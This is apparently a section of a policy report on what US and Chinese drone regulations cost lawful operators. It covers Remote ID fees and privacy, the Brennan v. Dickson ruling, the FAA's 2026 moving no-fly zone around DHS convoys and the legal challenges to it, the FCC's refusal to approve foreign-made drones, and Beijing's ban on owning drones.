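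A humanoid that keeps walking towards a crowd would be harder to stop by hand. The law treats it as property, so the limits on police force against a person don't protect it. Officers would still have to consider the bystanders it might fall on, and the city might have to compensate the owner if the robot turned out to be harmless.

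## What the controls cost lawful users

Most people who register a drone, fit a transmitter or apply for permission to fly would have done no harm anyway. The controls still cost them money and reduce their flying time. Some also lose privacy, the chance to film a news event, or the right to own the machine. Some bystanders also lose out, including wheelchair users whose path a robot blocks and spectators whose phones a police jammer cuts off.

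### Equipment and fees

When the FAA issued the Remote ID rule, it estimated the net cost at about $227 million over ten years, or $26.6 million a year. It had estimated about $582 million for the 2019 proposal, which included internet reporting. Both totals discount future costs by 3% a year. The FAA's registers held 865,505 entries in mid-2022, so the final rule's estimated cost is roughly $31 a year per entry.

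Costs vary widely around that average. A hobbyist who buys a new drone with a built-in transmitter pays little beyond the five-dollar registration, but the owner of older or home-built aircraft has to buy add-on modules. According to the FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024*, hobbyists who make at least half their flights at recognised flying sites own ten aircraft on average, compared with 2.5 for other hobbyists. If a module costs $100, equipping all ten aircraft costs $1,000. Sharing one module among them costs only $100, but moving it between aircraft is a nuisance at the field.

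### Lost flying time

Model-aircraft flyers depend most on the exemption for recognised sites. The FAA invited 97,857 registered operators to take its survey, and about a quarter responded. Among recreational flyers, 77% made less than a tenth of their flights at these sites, while 16% made at least nine-tenths there. People who called themselves model-aircraft operators averaged 132 flights a year, compared with 30 for those who called themselves drone operators. Remote ID therefore most affects a minority who fly often. A club member with a recognised field nearby is little affected, but someone who has always flown from a farmer's meadow must fit a module or drive to a recognised site.

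The survey went to registered operators, so it can't show how many people gave up flying. The FAA's count of recreational registrants fell 31%, from 538,172 in May 2022 to 371,334 in November 2025, while commercial registrations rose. Remote ID may explain part of the fall, since operators had to comply from 2023. But many hobbyists may have switched to exempt drones under 250 grams.

Getting permission to fly a drone near an airport is less of a burden than it used to be. DroneXL reports that LAANC, the automatic approval system, issued 688,716 approvals from January to November 2025, 9.2% more than in the same months of 2024. That count leaves out flights that people abandoned because the paperwork would take too long, since those leave no record.

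A delay that grounds an emergency drone can affect several services at once. In the survey, 41% of the police, fire and rescue organisations with drones shared their programme with another organisation.

### Who can see the operator

Remote ID lets a stranger with a phone find the person flying a drone. In ASSURE's A83 study, 58% of flights stayed within a tenth of a nautical mile (185 metres) of the operator, about two minutes' walk. A hobbyist who flies from the back garden broadcasts the location of their home.

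In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Remote ID rule against a privacy challenge from Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who flies drones, and RaceDayQuads, the drone shop he owns. They argued that the rule violates the Fourth Amendment by letting the government track operators constantly without a warrant. Judge Pillard wrote for the court that it is "hard to see what could be private" about flying outdoors. Earlier cases had found no reasonable expectation of privacy in a car's movements on public roads, or in a fenced garden visible from a passing aircraft.

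Brennan had asked the court to strike down the whole rule, so he had to show that it could never be lawful. The court gave three reasons why it did not authorise the surveillance he feared:

- The rule makes owners install a transmitter but does not tell the police to monitor it.
- Drone flights are short and the signal is local. Hobbyists flew about seven times a month, for 94 minutes in total, and the signal reached about a mile. In an earlier case that the Supreme Court found unconstitutional, the government had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone locations.
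- The message contains no name, and only the FAA could match the serial number to an owner.

The last two reasons are weaker now. The court noted that the FAA would have to amend its privacy notice before police could use owners' records for purposes beyond aviation safety and security. The FAA widened the notice in 2023, and its DiSCVR tool now lets officers with accounts look up those records directly. Researchers have also shown that networks of receivers can log flights for months. The court left room for a later challenge by someone who can show that the government has tracked them continuously or intruded on the privacy of their home.

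*Brennan* also doesn't settle the complaint about strangers, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. Crowell & Moring warned in 2020 that public access to location data could expose operators to unwanted attention. The court found that Brennan had not shown that the harms he feared had happened, but he could hardly have done so, since operators did not yet have to transmit. Nobody seems to count confrontations that began with a Remote ID signal, so the size of the risk is unknown. Some neighbours certainly react badly to drones, though the California man who had his son shoot one down did not need an app to find it.

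Defenders of the rule reply that closed owner records and session IDs that change with each flight limit the exposure. Neither measure hides where the operator is standing, but leaving that position out of the message, as Japan does, would hide it.

### The moving no-fly zone

On 16 January 2026 the FAA banned drones within 3,000 feet (914 metres) to the side of, and 1,000 feet above, the facilities and "mobile assets" of three federal departments. The ban covered the ground convoys of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to the text reproduced in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Petition for Review of an Order of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2026). Violators risked criminal charges, fines and the loss of their licences. An earlier notice had strongly advised operators to keep away from the Defense and Energy departments' assets, but did not cover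 DHS vehicles on land.

Drone operators could not tell where the ban applied. Immigration agents often drive unmarked cars, and the zones did not appear on the FAA's map of restrictions or in its planning apps, according to DroneXL (2026). Each vehicle closed about one square mile (2.6 square kilometres) of airspace, and the closed area moved with it. A few dozen vehicles spread across Minneapolis, which covers less than 60 square miles, could have closed most of the city. The government had sent more than 3,000 agents there.

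News organisations, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, demanded on 28 January that the FAA rescind the notice imposing the ban, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Replaces Controversial Roving Drone TFR NOTAM After Legal Challenge*. On 16 March Rob Levine, a Minneapolis photojournalist, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. He filed an emergency motion on 10 April, and five days later the FAA replaced the notice with one that dropped the flight bans and criminal penalties (DroneXL (2026)). Levine called the change "a big win" in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Levine v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2026), but he had been unable to use his drones during three months of major news in his city.

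Five civil-liberties and photographers' groups still want a ruling on the FAA's drone flight ban, which the agency has withdrawn. In their 4 September brief, *Brief of American Civil Liberties Union Foundation* (2026), they point out that the FAA can still penalise flights made while the ban was in force and can bring it back without public comment. The agency's record of its decision is four pages long and consists of the notice and an email thread. Cope (2026) presents the case of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that joined the brief, in *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction*. The court may decide that the withdrawal ended the dispute.

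The groups argue that the ban's real purpose was to stop people filming immigration raids. They cite 2014 recordings, obtained by the Associated Press, which show that the FAA worked with police to close airspace over protests in Ferguson, Missouri, "to keep the media out". They also cite an October 2025 ban on drones within 15 nautical miles of central Chicago, which DHS requested during an immigration operation. This history is suggestive, but it doesn't prove what officials intended in January.

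The second argument made by the ACLU and its allies doesn't depend on motive. Under a 1968 Supreme Court case, *United States v. O'Brien*, a rule that incidentally restricts speech must serve a substantial interest and restrict speech no more than is essential. The FAA said it wanted to warn operators away from protected vehicles for the safety of "the flying public". The groups reply that the ban made operators less safe because they could break it unknowingly, and that the FAA could already impose penalties of up to $20,000 for deliberate or reckless interference with government activities. Not every court would apply this test. In 2024 another federal appeals court held that drone flight restrictions did not raise a free-speech question at all, a ruling the groups call a mistake.

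The notice allowed officials to seize or destroy only drones that they deemed a credible threat, so the brief overstates the danger when it says that operators risked losing their drones to gunfire whether or not a flight posed a security risk. Still, an operator could not know how an agent would judge a drone.

Supporters of some restriction have a reasonable concern, because a drone can follow agents or interfere with an arrest. But pilots cannot reliably avoid a moving zone around an unmarked car unless they are told where it is, which would reveal the car. Stadium restrictions have published boundaries, so pilots can know where they apply. For unmarked cars, a law that penalizes interfering is easier to obey than a ban on being nearby, because pilots can control their own conduct without knowing who is in every passing car.

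The ban also affected people who weren't journalists. The aviation magazine FLYING reported critics' complaints about its effect on commercial and public-safety work. The notice recommended that anyone with an overriding public reason to fly, such as firefighting or search and rescue, coordinate in advance with the department concerned. Its examples did not include journalism.

*FAA Investigates Drone Pilot Who Films Animal Abusers* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a cattle ranch asked the FAA for strict drone rules because, it said, lawful flights overhead threatened "food security". A restriction on those grounds could protect the ranch from scrutiny as much as from danger. The FAA's proposed process for restricting flights over critical infrastructure would require applicants to show that a restriction is necessary. How strictly the agency applies that requirement will matter a good deal to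 people who film farms and factories.

### Exclusion by origin

Since 22 December 2025, the FCC has refused new approvals for foreign-made drones. Radio equipment generally needs FCC approval before companies can sell it in the United States, so the refusal keeps new foreign models off the market, though people can still fly the drones they already own. Even operators who register, broadcast identification and ask permission can't buy the new models.

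Supporters of the FCC's decision worry that drones could send data to a foreign government or let someone abroad take control of them, and that flight records from a whole fleet could be combined into a detailed map of sensitive places. DroneXL, which opposes the decision, concedes that figures on how people fly don't address these concerns, but objects that the FCC acted without the security audit Congress required. In *drone ban*, a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Bode calls the policy protectionist and says the government has offered no hard evidence for it.

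The cost depends on how easily buyers can find a substitute, and DJI made more than 96% of the drones that A83's receivers detected. The Oregon Department of Aviation surveyed 25 state transportation departments and found that they had grounded or restricted 467 drones. Wisconsin had lost its whole fleet and Colorado 90%. These losses presumably come from separate limits on what public agencies may fly, since the FCC's refusal does not apply to existing drones. The survey put the national exposure at between $50 million and $2 billion, a range too wide to be very useful.

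Exclusion may also make lawful drones harder to identify. In SkySafe's 2024 tests, DJI's Remote ID had only minor issues, while several smaller makers' drones failed. If buyers switch to makers whose transmitters work less well, or keep flying older drones that have no transmitter, receivers will detect fewer lawful flights.

### Beijing's ban on private drones

Beijing has gone much further than the American rules. It restricted flying first, then buying, then owning.

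| From | New restriction | What an owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | No flights anywhere in the city without approval | Buy, keep and sell drones |
| May 2026 | No sales, rentals or bringing drones into the city | Keep a drone after registering it with the police |
| 15 November 2026 | No owning or storing drones | Nothing, without an exemption |

The Beijing Municipal Government announced the flight restriction in *Entire Beijing Region Designated as 'No Drone Zone'* (2025). No other Chinese city had banned drone sales as broadly as Beijing's May rules did, according to Caixin's *Beijing to Impose Sweeping Drone Sales Ban From May 1* (2026). The rules gave existing owners three months to register under their real names. Wang (2026) reported in *Beijing approves new drone regulations* that the city would also set up dedicated zones for research, education and industrial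 testing.

In late June a small crewed plane crashed into Beijing's tallest skyscraper, killing the pilot and injuring 13 other people. On 13 September the city announced that it would also ban drone possession, as Associated Press' *Beijing bans drone possession in the city* (2026) reported. The ban covers about 16,400 square kilometres, including the surrounding countryside, and violators risk a fine and confiscation. Officials may exempt flights for counterterrorism, law enforcement, emergency relief, agriculture or scientific research. Before the deadline, owners could sell their drones at approved buy-back points or online, or take them out of the municipality, according to The Straits Times' *Drone ownership ban comes into force in Beijing over security concerns* (2026).

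Other Chinese cities have lighter rules. TechSpot's *Beijing now bans owning and storing drones* (2026) notes that many have no-fly zones around sensitive places, but only Beijing bans ownership. Since February, Shanghai has had zones, covering about 46% of its urban area, where people can fly small drones without applying first, according to the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Shanghai to implement new drone regulations* (2026).

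### What people accept

There is little good evidence on which of these burdens the public and drone users would accept. The FAA surveys registered operators on what they fly, how often and where, but not on which rules they think are fair. In 2023, model-aircraft operators complained in their responses that they did not consider themselves drone operators, and the agency changed its questions to tell the two groups apart.

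The comments on the Remote ID proposal came from people who cared enough to write, so they don't show what most operators thought. The Chicago alderman's survey on delivery robots has the same weakness. A more useful survey would ask a random sample about specific trade-offs, such as whether an operator's position should be visible to strangers or only to the police.

### Weighing the costs

Many courts, including Germany's and Canada's constitutional courts, judge whether a restriction is proportionate. They ask whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a lighter restriction would work about as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden that remains. The *O'Brien* test resembles the first three steps.

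Even Brennan accepted that Remote ID has a legitimate aim, telling the court that the system was "very much appropriate" when officials tied it to real safety and security concerns. It serves that aim fairly well with careless operators, but much less well with smugglers.

Supporters add that lawful operators gain from the system. The main industry association, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, backed the FAA in *Brennan*. The FAA released the Remote ID rule in the same week as another rule that allowed some flights over people without a waiver, and night flights by operators with the right training and lights. Officials are more willing to permit such flights when they can find out who is responsible for them.

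The weakest part of Remote ID is the public broadcast of the operator's position. Session IDs and a position that only police could read would protect operators better, but guards and neighbours would then depend on the police. That design looks better where officers can respond quickly, but it is hard to justify where they take an hour to arrive. Otherwise, the burden seems modest for most flyers, because new drones broadcast automatically. The FAA could ease the burden on flyers with home-built aircraft by recognising more flying sites.

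Beijing's aim of protecting the capital is also legitimate. The best argument for the ban is that it leaves hardly any lawful drones in the city, so police can act on every one they see. A ban on possession also lets them act before take-off. The ban would not have prevented the June crash, because that aircraft had a pilot aboard. Someone planning an attack could still smuggle in a drone or build one, although the ban makes both harder.

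The ban is hardest to justify when compared with less restrictive measures. Beijing already required approval for every flight and had stopped sales, and its registration rules had been in force for only four and a half months when it announced the ban. The city's stated reason is the security of the capital, which doesn't explain why those measures were not enough. The United States forbids most drone flights around central Washington but lets residents own drones and fly them elsewhere. In Beijing, even someone who flew only on holiday in another province has to give up the drone or keep it outside the municipality.

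The ban may also discourage hobbyists elsewhere from registering their drones, and a register works only if lawful owners are willing to join it. Owners in Beijing who obeyed the May rules gave the police their names, and about six weeks after the registration period ended, the city told them to get rid of their drones.
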